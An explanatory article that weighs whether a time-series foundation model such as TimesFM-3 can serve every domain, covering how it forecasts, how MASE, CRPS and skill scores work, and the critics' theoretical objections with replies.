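# Can a foundation model be built for a data type such as time series, or only for a domain such as weather?

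## What is a foundation model, and what exactly is in dispute?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. Large language models are the best-known examples. A single training run on a vast body of text produces a model that can translate, summarize and write code. Researchers now use the term outside language too. Some foundation models forecast any series of numbers over time, such as ice cream sales or electricity demand, and others cover one field, such as the weather. A weather model's training data all come from one physical system, the atmosphere, whereas a general forecasting model's training data may have little in common except their format. Forecasters disagree about whether a common format is enough to build a foundation model on.

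Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It means any model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, engineers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, by hiding words in sentences and having the model predict them, so nobody had to label the text. This expensive first stage is called pretraining. In fine-tuning, a user continues the training on a smaller set of data from the task at hand. Zero-shot use skips fine-tuning. A shop owner could give a pretrained model two years of daily sales and get a forecast for next month, although the model never trained on that shop's figures.

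Bommasani and colleagues did not tie the term to a data type or a domain. They required broad training data but did not specify what kind of breadth they meant, and a survey four years later, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), keeps the same elements. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, attempts a firmer definition, in which training data are broad if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. General web text meets this definition but weather data do not, so a weather model would not be a foundation model, however accurate it is. A collection of sales, traffic and hospital series might well count as broad. The paper itself says such notions are probably too vague for regulation.

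The phrase "many tasks" also means something narrower for a time-series foundation model (TSFM) than for a language model, which does many kinds of task. Developers pretrain a TSFM on series from many sources or on artificial ones, and it mostly does forecasting, so its tasks vary in what it forecasts. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for these models, has 97 tasks, all of them forecasting, because it counts each combination of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length separately.

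### Data types and domains

A data type is a way of arranging data, such as a series of numbers over time, whatever the data stand for. A domain is a field, such as weather, whose data share a source and a generating mechanism. Google released a model for each in August 2026. TimesFM-3 accepts any numerical series. WeatherNext 3, a global weather model, takes in live satellite observations, trains on weather-station records and forecasts at a resolution of up to about 5 km. Either model could in principle forecast hourly temperatures in Melbourne, but only TimesFM-3 would also accept a Melbourne café's hourly revenue.

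Tables are another data type, with a row for each case and a column for each attribute. Consumer credit is a domain whose records usually come as tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents a model for tables of every kind. It also shows that data types can overlap, because a time series can be rewritten as a table. Its developers converted each series in a forecasting benchmark into a table of calendar and seasonal features, and the general tabular model ranked sixth among 29 methods without fine-tuning on time series.

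Graphs show the difference between a data type and a domain most clearly. A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, such as people and friendships in a social network or atoms and bonds in a molecule. Graphs are a data type, while social networks are a domain, and hardly anyone would expect what makes two people friends to resemble what binds carbon to oxygen. Bommasani and colleagues mixed the two in their examples of "modalities" to which similar methods had come to be applied, listing images and tables, which are data types, with protein sequences and organic molecules, which belong to particular sciences.

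The boundary between domains is partly a matter of choice. Aksu and colleagues define a series' domain as the field or industry it comes from, and sort their test data into seven: economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud operations. They believe a universal forecasting model should perform well in all of them. But series from the same industry can be produced by different mechanisms. Energy, for example, includes both electricity demand, which depends on people's routines, and solar output, which depends on the sun and clouds. Forecasting demand with a model trained on solar output therefore involves a new mechanism, even though both series belong to the benchmark's energy domain.

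Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the bluntest objection to models for a whole data type. In *Position*, they argue that a time series is only a container, with no meaning that carries over between domains. To judge that objection or the replies to it, readers need to know what such a model does with the numbers it receives.

### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

TimesFM-3 has about 330 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google has published no separate paper on it, but Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, explain how it works using the example of a retail chain that sells ice cream and wants to forecast its daily sales for the next 30 days. The chain has 960 days of past sales and visitor counts, and a promotion calendar that covers those days and the coming 30. Forecasters call the visitor counts and the promotion calendar covariates, which are additional series or known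 future facts given to the model along with the target, here daily sales.

The model first rescales each series separately. Roughly, it subtracts a typical level, divides by a typical spread, and reverses both steps at the end. A kiosk that sells 40 cones a day and a chain that sells 40,000 then produce inputs of similar size, so the same parameters can serve both.

Next the model cuts each series into patches of 32 consecutive steps, so the 960 days of sales become 30 patches. It converts each patch into a token, which plays roughly the role that a word does in a language model. The model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives the network's width as 1,280, so each token is a list of 1,280 numbers. Each token for the promotion calendar joins the current patch to later patches, so it includes information about upcoming promotions. For the 30 days ahead, the model appends placeholder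 tokens. The placeholders for sales and visitor counts are blank because those values aren't known yet, but the promotion dates are filled in.

The tokens then pass through 20 transformer layers. A transformer's central operation is attention, which updates each token with a weighted mixture of other tokens, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. TimesFM-3 alternates between attention over time and attention across series. Attention over time draws only on the past of the same series, so a weekly pattern or rising trend can influence the forecast. Attention across series combines tokens that cover the same period, so sales and promotions can affect each other's tokens. In Jain and Sen's example, the model uses the chain's history of higher sales during promotions to forecast a rise of about 20% on each planned promotion day. Without the promotion calendar, it only continues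 the weekly pattern.

The model uses the placeholders to compute nine quantiles for every future day, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. A 10th percentile of 400 means that the model estimates a one in ten chance of sales below 400. The median serves as the point forecast. Google Research's documentation, *TimesFM*, gives two practical limits: the model uses only the latest 15,360 steps of history, and it joins several output patches together when the horizon is long.

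All this happens in a single pass. Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch, treated the result as data, and used it to forecast the next, so errors accumulated. The single pass depends on a training method called contiguous patch masking, which *Timestral* (2026), the paper on a rival model, traces to a forecaster named TiRex. During training, the developers blank out runs of consecutive patches and have the model forecast across the gap. A run of *r* blank patches after a visible one trains the model to forecast up to *r* + 1 patches ahead.

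The model's parameters do not change while it forecasts, and its inputs are arrays of numbers with no label identifying them as ice-cream sales. Anything the model contributes beyond the chain's own records must therefore come from its design or from its pretraining corpus of more than a trillion time points. The model card lists the sources of that corpus but not their shares. The sources are the pretraining collection that accompanies GIFT-Eval (minus the datasets that overlap with another benchmark), Wikimedia page views, popular Google searches, and synthetic series.

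### Older methods and the usual scores

Forecasters judge these models against much simpler methods. The simplest one that accounts for seasonality is seasonal naive, which repeats the value from one season earlier. For weekly seasonality, the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's value. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* points out that no forecast can improve on this method when each value equals the value one season before plus random noise.

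ARIMA, a standard statistical method since the 1970s, predicts the next value from recent values and its own recent errors, usually after replacing the series with its step-to-step changes to remove the trend. The Theta method became popular after doing particularly well in the M3 forecasting competition. Hyndman and Billah (2001) showed in *Unmasking the Theta method* that its several pages of algebra amount to simple exponential smoothing with drift. This method takes an average of past values, giving recent ones more weight, and adds a constant step up or down per period.

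A statistician can run ARIMA or Theta on any time series, so methods for the whole data type are not new. These older methods fit their parameters separately to each series or dataset, as Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) explain in *t0*, the report on their own time series foundation model (TSFM). A TSFM is new in that its parameters have already been learned from other data.

To compare methods across series of very different size, forecasters need a measure of error without units. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found many of the existing measures unusable in common situations and proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

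$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{mean absolute error of the forecast}}{\text{mean absolute error of a naive forecast on the series' own past}}$$

The benchmarks discussed here use seasonal naive in the denominator. The following example shows how it works, using invented figures for a shop's quarterly ice-cream sales in thousands.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
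| Year 2 | 24 | 56 | 86 | 34 |
| Year 3, seasonal naive forecast | 24 | 56 | 86 | 34 |
| Year 3, model's median forecast | 27 | 65 | 88 | 38 |
| Year 3, actual sales | 30 | 62 | 92 | 40 |

Within the known history, seasonal naive would have missed the second year by 4, 6, 6 and 4, and the average of 5 is the denominator. In the third year the model misses by 3, 3, 4 and 2, an average of 3, so its MASE is 3/5 = 0.6. Seasonal naive misses by 6 each quarter, so its MASE is 6/5 = 1.2. It is above 1 because growth was faster in the third year than in the second.

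MASE takes account of the point forecast only. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole forecast distribution. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than *x*, and *y* is the actual outcome, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

where the second term is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upward. The score is low when the forecast puts most of its probability close to what happened. In practice benchmarks approximate it from quantiles. For a quantile at level *q* with predicted value *ŷ*, the loss is 2*q*(*y* − *ŷ*) if the outcome lies above the prediction and 2(1 − *q*)(*ŷ* − *y*) if it lies below.

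In the winter quarter of the third year, actual sales were 30. For brevity, this example uses only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A forecast of 22, 27 and 33 has losses of 1.6, 3.0 and 0.6, an average of 1.7. A vaguer forecast of 2, 27 and 53 averages 4.4. An overconfident forecast of 26, 27 and 28 averages 2.5, since the outcome fell outside its range. All three would get the same MASE because they have the same median.

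Benchmarks usually rescale scores once more. GIFT-Eval divides a model's MASE and CRPS by those of seasonal naive on the same test data, as *This Time is Different* (2025) describes. In the ice-cream example, that gives 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, or half the error of seasonal naive. A published "MASE" is often this second ratio rather than the one Hyndman and Koehler defined.

The skill score expresses the same comparison as a percentage reduction in error. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, compute it as

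$$S=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

where *E* is the model's error on a task, *B* is the error of seasonal naive and *R* is the number of tasks. (They also cap extreme ratios.) The geometric mean ensures that halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. Suppose the ice-cream model also forecasts a share price and gets a ratio of 0.98 there, almost no gain. Its skill score over both tasks is 1 − √(0.5 × 0.98) = 0.30, or 30%. The 30% describes neither task, and a reader who saw only that figure could not tell that nearly all the gain came from ice cream. Any benchmark that averages over domains has this weakness.

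*Introducing t0-beta* (The Forecasting Company, 2026) lists scores for TimesFM-3 on two benchmarks. On GIFT-Eval, its point forecasts had a third less error than seasonal naive (relative MASE 0.6668), and its full distributions had 54% less (relative CRPS 0.4557). On fev-bench, it had 48.7% skill. Those were leading scores in September 2026, but a month later *Introducing Timestral* (Mistral, 2026) reported first place for Mistral's own model.

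### Three separate claims

Scores like these are used as evidence for quite different claims. The most modest is that a model for a whole data type is useful. Sen and Zhou (2025) argue in *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* that businesses have traditionally built a separate model for each forecasting task, which is slow and takes expertise, and that a zero-shot model removes much of that work. To support this claim, the forecasts need only be good enough to justify what they cost. A retailer with 50,000 products and no statisticians might do well with such a model even if an expert could forecast every product better. Even Dai and colleagues grant that broad pretraining has its uses.

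A further claim is that the model is good *because* its training data span many domains. In *Against Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), shako, a pseudonymous author who built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, describes the field as betting that pretraining across domains, and increasingly on synthetic data, will teach a model temporal patterns that recur in many kinds of data. shako thinks the bet is reasonable but expects these models to have only limited uses. A high benchmark score cannot show that breadth is the cause, because the model's size, architecture and synthetic training data may all contribute. In the last phase of training t0-alpha, for example, Meyer and colleagues took only 8% of the series directly from real datasets, made 26% by blending real series, and generated the other 66% with programs. Isolating the effect of breadth requires training the same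 model with and without the other domains.

The most ambitious claim is that a general model matches or beats a model built for the domain. Beating seasonal naive or ARIMA is not evidence for this, because neither method contains any knowledge of a particular field. A fair test compares the general model with whatever specialists would use, given the inputs they would use. In weather, that means a system like WeatherNext 3 with its satellite observations, which puts a time-series model that has only one station's temperature record at a large disadvantage. This test doesn't show whether a general model's accuracy comes from the variety of its training data. The model could lose even if it does, or win mostly because its developers had more data from the field or more computing power than the specialists did.

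## Why might time series be the wrong category for a foundation model?

Dai and colleagues object that time series are only a "container", their word for a data type, and not a modality. A modality also has regularities that hold wherever the data come from. They argue that images are a modality because a cat in a photograph is still a cat if it moves to the left, and because edges follow the same laws of optics whether they outline a cat or a car. A network that has learned about edges from one collection of images can therefore apply what it learned to another. They also count language as a modality, because the word "apple" has a small set of meanings that it keeps from recipes to poems. A time series is a list of times with a number attached to each, and Dai and colleagues find nothing else that all such lists have in common.

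Dai and colleagues give spikes and flat lines as examples. A spike in a share price comes from traders' moods and a shortage of buyers or sellers, a spike in a heart trace from the electrical discharge of heart muscle, and a spike in a turbine's vibration from friction. A flat line at zero means a loose sensor in readings from an industrial battery, but a shop closed for the night in sales data. A general model that represents both flat lines in the same way can't distinguish them. Dai and colleagues expect a model trained on every domain to learn only what all domains share, and so to become an expensive way of smoothing data.

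The critics object to a single model that covers domains as different as fluid dynamics and finance. They support large models for groups of related domains. For example, they consider it sound to train on electricity load and road traffic together, because the two have similar daily cycles. The dispute is therefore about how different two domains can be before a shared model stops making sense.

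The cause of a spike matters to a forecaster only as far as it affects what comes next. A heart trace spikes about once a second, so a minute of recording contains about 60 spikes. A share price that jumps on a takeover bid has no earlier jumps at regular intervals. A model can therefore forecast the two series differently using only the numbers, without knowing that one is a heart trace.

The same goes for the flat lines if the history is long enough. A few weeks of records show that a shop's hourly sales drop to zero every evening and recover every morning, whereas a loose sensor leaves a flat line with no precedent. shako uses a similar example to illustrate what domains might have in common. When a heart rate or an asset price runs along steadily and then stays at zero, something has probably gone badly wrong. But the history isn't enough when a shop closes for a public holiday for the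 first time in its records, because its sales then look just like those of a shop whose till has failed. Dai and colleagues chose the flat line as an example of anomaly detection, where the task is to decide whether anything is wrong, so not knowing what the data means can do more damage than in forecasting.

Xilin Dai, their lead author, later worked on a model that gives some idea of how much such meaning improves forecasts. *Pythia* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a single forecasting model on many domains and gave it descriptions of what each series measures, dated events and related series. In a controlled comparison on a benchmark with eight domains, the version with this context had 30.2% less error than seasonal naive (relative MASE 0.6981), and the version without it had 28.5% less (0.7148). The context helped in 17 of 29 groups of tasks, while several groups in finance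 and health care did better without it. Another design might get more out of the descriptions, but here most of the improvement over seasonal naive came from the numbers alone.

### The formal argument

Dai and colleagues also put their case in mathematical form. A series of *T* steps with *C* values at each step is a point in a space of *d* = *T* × *C* dimensions, so 32 days of one shop's sales are a point in 32 dimensions. A symmetry of a domain is a transformation that turns every valid series in that domain into another valid one. If Stab(*D*ₖ) is the set of symmetries of domain *k*, the symmetries common to all domains are

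$$G_{\text{univ}}=\bigcap_k \mathrm{Stab}(D_k)$$

The first theorem is that the set of symmetries common to all the domains shrinks to the identity, the transformation that leaves everything unchanged. A model for one domain can treat series that differ only by a symmetry as a single case, which leaves it less to learn. A general model has no common symmetries to use beyond the identity, so it must learn over all *d* dimensions.

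To prove this, they give a transformation that some domains allow and others don't. Doubling every return in a financial series produces another plausible series of returns, but doubling the height of a healthy patient's heart trace can make it look like a sick patient's. They then appeal to the Ho-Kalman algorithm from control theory, which implies that any sequence of numbers could have come from some linear system. They conclude that no sequence is impossible, so no general rule can exclude any part of the space.

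The heart trace example removes at most one transformation, doubling, from the common set, and the theorem requires Dai and colleagues to remove all the others too. They do not consider, for example, starting the recording an hour later, which still produces a valid heart trace or temperature record. Doubling may also belong in the common set, since switching from volts to millivolts multiplies every value in a heart trace by 1,000 without changing the heartbeat it records. A forecasting model only has to scale its forecast along with the history, a property known as equivariance, which Dai and colleagues' own definition of a modality allows. The rescaling step in TimesFM-3 comes close to this.

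Symmetries also account for little of what makes images easy to learn. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in 150,528 dimensions, and treating all horizontally and vertically shifted copies as the same picture removes only two of those dimensions. Other regularities help much more. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and neighbouring values in many time series are similar too.

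Control theory may show that any sequence can occur, but that does not make all sequences equally likely. Some linear system could produce hourly temperatures that alternate between −30 °C and 35 °C, but no weather station records such a series. Suppose that a quantity ranges from 0 to 100 and that each hourly value is within 5 of the previous one. Every value after the first must then fall in a band no wider than a tenth of the range, so such series fill at most (1/10)²³ of the space of all possible 24-hour series. A model that has learned this one regularity can ignore nearly all of that space.

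A text file can also hold anything, including a recipe, a DNA sequence, a list of chess moves or gibberish, so by the same reasoning text would be a container and language models should fail. They work because people write only a tiny fraction of all possible strings. Dai and colleagues compare that fraction with the space of all number sequences, but the fair comparison is with the series that people actually record and want to forecast.

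shako accepts that such series have patterns in common but draws a different conclusion. People collect and publish series that are fairly well behaved, so in shako's view a model trained on them has learned about a curated collection and not about time series in general. That is a good reason to distrust such a model on sparse, erratic or broken data. But nobody needs forecasts of arbitrary sequences, and a model that handled most of the series people care about would still cover a data type rather than a domain.

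Dai and colleagues' other theorem concerns the number of training examples. To learn an arbitrary function on a container with error ε, they state, a model needs in the worst case

$$N\ge\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^{d}}\right)$$

examples, where Ω means "at least in proportion to". They give no proof, but the idea behind bounds of this type is simple. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and we cut it into intervals of width ε, the space contains (1/ε)^*d* cells. An arbitrary function can do something different in each cell, so the model needs an example from every one. With ε = 0.1 and 32 days of history, that makes 10³² examples, roughly 20 orders of magnitude more than the time points in TimesFM-3's corpus.

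If this bound described real forecasting, TimesFM-3 could hardly beat seasonal naive. Forecasting doesn't require learning arbitrary functions. "Repeat last week's value" and "average the last five values" are simple functions that a model can learn from few examples. The bound would also rule out the models for related domains that Dai and colleagues support. A symmetry with one adjustable amount, such as a shift in time, removes one dimension, so a domain with three such symmetries would still need 10²⁹ examples.

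### Identical histories with different futures

Dai and colleagues have a better argument against a common defence of general models, the mixture of experts. This is a network with several specialised sub-networks and a router that selects which of them process each input, so in principle it could use different sub-networks for finance and physics. But the router selects using only the numbers, and two processes can produce the same numbers and then diverge.

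Their example is the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In finance, they write, it could come from a random walk with upward drift, in which case the next value will be around 6. In a control system it could be a quantity approaching a setpoint of 10, the value at which the controller is meant to hold it, in which case the rise will slow down. Their equation for the control system is

$$x_{t+1}=\alpha x_t+(1-\alpha)S,\qquad 0<\alpha<1,\quad S=10$$

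The example fails as printed. Subtracting *x*ₜ from both sides gives

$$x_{t+1}-x_t=(1-\alpha)(S-x_t)$$

Each step covers the same fraction of the remaining distance, so the steps shrink as the distance does. Going from 1 to 2 covers one ninth of a distance of 9, so α is 8/9. The next step is one ninth of 8, or 0.89, and the series continues 2.89, 3.68, 4.38 instead of 3, 4, 5. No other α gives equal steps either. Unless the data were very noisy, a router could distinguish the two processes.

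Suppose a 5-litre tank takes in one litre a minute until it is full and a valve closes. Its readings after each minute are exactly 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the next one is 5. A quantity that keeps growing by one each minute can have the same five readings, but its next value is 6. A model that considers the two equally likely and minimises squared error forecasts 5.5, which is wrong in both cases. A model built for 5-litre tanks would forecast 5.

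Mixing domains does cause this problem, but the harm is limited. A model such as TimesFM-3 forecasts quantiles, so it can put the lower ones at 5 and the upper ones at 6 instead of predicting a value that neither process produces. A longer record might show that the tank also stopped at 5 during an earlier filling, which would leave little doubt. And if tanks vary in size, a model trained only on tanks has the same problem until someone gives it this tank's capacity.

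Some developers of general models acknowledge such conflicts. In their slides for *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into a part that falls with scale and a part that doesn't. The second part includes noise and "irreconcilable goals", and they expect time series to have more of these goals. Several of these researchers also worked on Chronos, a leading family of forecasting models.

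Experiments are needed to show how much harm the conflicts do in practice, and Ross points out in *On foundation models for time series* (2026) that Dai and colleagues offer none. They do cite earlier work as evidence that training on other domains can reduce accuracy, but one of the cited papers, *Intra-domain and cross-domain transfer learning for time series data* (2022) by Otović, Njirjak and colleagues, found mostly the opposite. Otović and colleagues used six datasets: three of earthquake recordings and one each of spoken words, muscle signals and S&P 500 prices. They trained networks on one dataset, continued the training on a small sample from another, and compared the results with those of networks trained on the small sample alone.

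Pretraining on a different domain improved accuracy in 161 of 192 comparisons. Related data helped more often. On earthquake tasks, other earthquake data helped in 43 of 48 cases, while speech, muscle or stock data helped in 52 of 72. The counts are somewhat biased towards pretraining, because each pretrained network was scored on the best of ten fine-tuning settings in every run, and the network it was compared with was not. Even allowing for that, the study provides little evidence that unrelated data usually do harm.

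### Missing context and short histories

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting* that general models leave out useful information specific to each domain. Weather depends on terrain and air pressure, while share prices depend on news and traders' orders. No single network can take in all these kinds of information, they say, so developers of general models drop most of it and accept a higher Bayes error, which is the lowest error any method can reach with the inputs it has. They also argue that domains governed by different laws call for different network designs, and cite competition winners as evidence.

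An ice-cream kiosk illustrates how missing context raises that minimum. Suppose that it sells 400 cones on a normal day and 480 on a promotion day, and that promotions fall at random on one day in five. Without the promotion calendar, the forecast with the smallest mean squared error is the average, 416, and its root mean squared error is 32 cones. With the calendar the error is zero. In general, if *Y* is the outcome, *X* the history and *U* the missing context, then leaving out *U* raises the lowest possible mean squared error by

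$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,U]\,\big|\,X\big)\big]$$

which is the variation that the context explains and the history doesn't. Dai and colleagues make the same point about policy changes and other shocks, under the name "Autoregressive Blindness Bound", and propose to feed such outside information into the forecasting system.

The formula applies equally to a model for a single domain. A weather model that received only one station's past temperatures would also lack terrain and air pressure, so the formula supports richer inputs but is not, by itself, an argument against training on many domains. Richer inputs are harder to arrange in a model for every domain, because all the domains must share an input format, and a map of mountains does not fit into it as easily as a promotion calendar. But Ma and colleagues overstate the problem when they include a foreign stock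 market among the inputs that a single model cannot properly combine, since a stock index is a time series and TimesFM-3 would accept it as a covariate.

Their other theoretical argument is that time series, unlike text, are scarce, because measuring more often does not make a history longer. In TFB, a forecasting benchmark, traffic and electricity each have nearly 200,000 time steps, while four of the ten domains, including stocks and health care, have no more than 2,500 each. Ma and colleagues claim in their introduction that the error of a model trained on a history of length *T* has a lower bound proportional to 1/√*T*, whatever the network's design.

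In their appendix they derive something else. They start from a theorem based on work by Vitaly Kuznetsov and Mehryar Mohri, by which every model *h* in a class *H* satisfies, with high probability,

$$E_{\text{long run}}(h)\le E_{\text{history}}(h)+2R_m+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(a/\delta')}{2m}}$$

The left side is the model's expected error in the long run. The first term on the right is its average error over the *T* steps of the history. The second is larger when models in the class are better able to fit pure noise. In the third, *M* is the largest possible loss and δ′ reflects the accepted risk that the inequality fails. Because neighbouring observations resemble each other, a history of *T* steps carries only about as much information as *m* = *T*/*a* independent observations, where *a* is the gap needed for the past to lose its influence. If that influence fades exponentially, *a* needs to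 grow only with the logarithm of *T*, and the third term shrinks roughly as 1/√*T*.

The inequality sets an upper limit on the error. It guarantees that a model will not do much worse in the long run than on its training history, but it doesn't rule out that the model does better. The theorem also assumes that the series settles into a stable distribution, which hardly suits financial markets, which Ma and colleagues themselves describe as heavily non-stationary.

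But the intuition behind their claim is sound in simple cases. Suppose a shop's sales rise every December, and the size of the rise varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Ten years of records contain ten Decembers, so an estimate of the typical rise has a standard error of 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. Hourly records don't reduce this error, because they cover the same ten Decembers.

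Records from other shops can narrow the estimate. With 100 shops that have the same typical rise and vary independently, the standard error drops to 0.3 points. If half of the variance comes from shocks that hit every shop in the same year, such as a recession, it drops only to about 2.2 points. shako had the same problem with 1.7 million series that all covered the same few years. A short history is therefore a reason to learn from other series, if they share the relevant pattern. Series from another domain may help because different shocks affect them, but only if their December pattern is similar to the shop's.

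### What specialists know about their fields

shako's own case, in the essay of March 2026, rests on what experts know before they see any data. Every field has constraints that limit which forecasts make sense: physics in electricity, computing capacity in the pricing of databases, day-to-day operations in retail. At the Federal Reserve, shako saw forecasts of the ten-year interest rate that depended on a theory linking bonds of different maturities, inflation-protected securities and swaps.

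Bond yields are a simple example of such a link. If a one-year bond yields 4% and a two-year bond yields 5% a year, then the interest rate that borrowers and lenders agree on today for the second year has to be about 6%, because 1.05² ≈ 1.04 × 1.06. At any other rate, traders could make a risk-free profit. A general model given all three rates as series might learn this relation approximately, but its forecasts could still violate it. An economist instead writes the equation into the model, which then has one fewer quantity to estimate.

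In shako's view, covariates can't replace such structure. Business series often have only 24 monthly observations, and a flexible model that searches for connections among many short series will find some that are only noise. An expert can prevent this by building a model that excludes those connections.

Experts also decide what to forecast. At Amazon, shako and colleagues forecast units per customer rather than only units, and at Stripe they spent nearly a year working out how to group customers and how long to follow each group. These decisions often matter more than the choice of model. But people have to make them before using any model, general or specialised, so they don't count against general models in particular.

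shako supports all this with experience rather than measurements. Benchmarks don't settle the matter, because they usually compare general models with an automatic version of ARIMA and not with one that an expert has adapted to the field. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, gives a related warning, based on a review by Christoph Bergmeir, that researchers often implement the statistical methods poorly and then claim victory over them.

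shako fitted a small exponential smoothing model to each of about 800,000 of the 1.7 million series, and pulled the estimates for short, noisy series towards the average of the others. This method also learns from other series, but they all came from one company's customers, and shako had studied them for four years. Developers of a general model hope for a similar benefit from hospital admissions, river levels and web traffic. That can work only if these series have something in common that helps with forecasting.

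## What could series from unrelated domains have in common?

Hospital admissions, river levels and web traffic come from unrelated mechanisms, but their records have similar features. Admissions and web traffic both have a weekly cycle tied to the working week. River levels usually don't, but they have a yearly cycle, as admissions do. In all three series, a high value today makes a high value tomorrow more likely. The table lists patterns that occur in many domains.

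| Pattern | Why it recurs | Examples | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar cycles | Daylight, seasons and the working week shape both nature and human activity | Electricity demand, emergency calls | Repeat the value from the same hour, weekday or season |
| Trends | Populations, technologies and prices change gradually | Air passengers, carbon dioxide levels | Continue the rise or fall |
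| Persistence | Stores of water, heat or customers take time to fill or empty | River levels, subscriber numbers | Stay close to the latest value |
| Bounds | Counts can't be negative, and capacity is limited | Occupied hospital beds, hotel bookings | Exclude impossible values |
| Bursts | One event sets off others until the effect fades | Aftershocks, viral videos | Expect a decline after the peak |
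| Level shifts | Someone changes the system, or part of it breaks | Traffic after a road closure, sales after a price cut | Start from the new level |

The details of a pattern can differ between domains. A restaurant may be busiest on Saturday, when an office building uses the least electricity. A model can learn from other domains that daily data often have a seven-day cycle, but it has to get the shape of the cycle from the history of the series it is given.

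Some domains also share a cause. Ross points out that weather affects both energy and transport. A cold spell increases demand for heating and reduces the number of cyclists, and neither returns to its usual level until the cold ends. A model trained on heating demand could learn how long such deviations tend to last, which would also help it forecast cycling.

### Pretraining as learning a prior

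A prior is the set of probabilities one assigns to the possibilities before seeing the data. Pretraining on many series gives a model something like a prior over the processes that generate series, and the model can then use a new series' history to infer which process probably produced it.

Suppose a café's sales today are 20 above their usual level. If sales follow a random walk, in which every change is permanent, the best forecast for tomorrow is also 20 above. If they vary randomly around a fixed level, the best forecast is the usual level. Now suppose the pretraining corpus contained equal numbers of both kinds of series, and the café's history is four times as probable under the second kind. The random walk then has a probability of 20%, and the best forecast is 0.2 × 20 = 4 above the usual level. If nine in ten series in the corpus had been random walks, the best forecast from the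 same history would be about 14 above. As the history grows, the evidence in it eventually outweighs the mix of series in the corpus.

Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, write the general case as

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}\mid \text{history}]=\int \mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}\mid \text{history},\phi]\;p(\phi\mid\text{history})\,d\phi$$

where *φ* stands for a generating process. The first factor is the forecast one would make if *φ* were the true process, and the second is the probability of *φ* given the history.

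Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) showed in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* how a model can learn this calculation through training, without developers programming it in. They chose a prior, repeatedly drew artificial datasets from it, hid some of the values and trained a transformer to predict them. The average loss is lowest when the predictions equal the exact Bayesian ones. For Gaussian processes, a family of random curves for which the exact predictions can be calculated, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from them. Müller and colleagues called this kind of model a prior-data fitted network, or PFN, hence the name TabPFN.

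Müller and colleagues chose their prior, whereas a general forecasting model gets its prior from its corpus. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that picking a task at random and then drawing data from it is the same as drawing data from a Bayesian mixture of all the tasks. They tested networks on sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumped at hidden moments, a simple kind of level shift. The best networks predicted about as well as the exact Bayesian algorithm. Real corpora are far more complicated, and nobody has exact Bayesian forecasts for them to compare a model's forecasts with.

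### What mixing domains costs

Under ideal conditions, a general model loses surprisingly little by covering many domains. The usual measure for this is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. Its unit is the nat. Let *p*ₖ(*x*) be the probability that an ideal model for domain *k* gives to a whole series *x*. A mixture that gives each domain *j* a weight *w*ⱼ assigns the series the probability

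$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)\;\ge\;w_k\,p_k(x)$$

The inequality holds because the terms for the other domains can't be negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln p_{\text{mix}}(x)\;\le\;-\ln p_k(x)+\ln\frac{1}{w_k}$$

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the domain's own model by at most ln(1/*w*ₖ), however long the series is. With ten equally weighted domains, that is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Over 10 steps, that is 0.23 nats per step, so the mixture typically gives each actual value about 21% less probability than the domain's own model does. Over 500 steps, it is 0.005 nats per step, or about 0.5% less probability.

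The mixture's total extra loss is highest when the domains have nothing in common, but nearly all of it then comes at the start. A few seconds of a heart trace are enough to rule out a share price, and from then on the mixture forecasts almost as well as a model for heart traces. The same derivation works for the future alone if *w*ₖ is domain *k*'s weight after the history. In the example of the 5-litre tank, the readings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 left two processes equally likely, so the extra loss from not knowing which one produced them is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

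Butera and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation. They created four artificial domains, in which each value depended on one, two, four or six previous values. They then trained small networks on single domains and on combinations. With the same length of history, networks trained on several domains consistently did worse on each domain than networks trained on it alone. With longer histories, they did as well and sometimes better.

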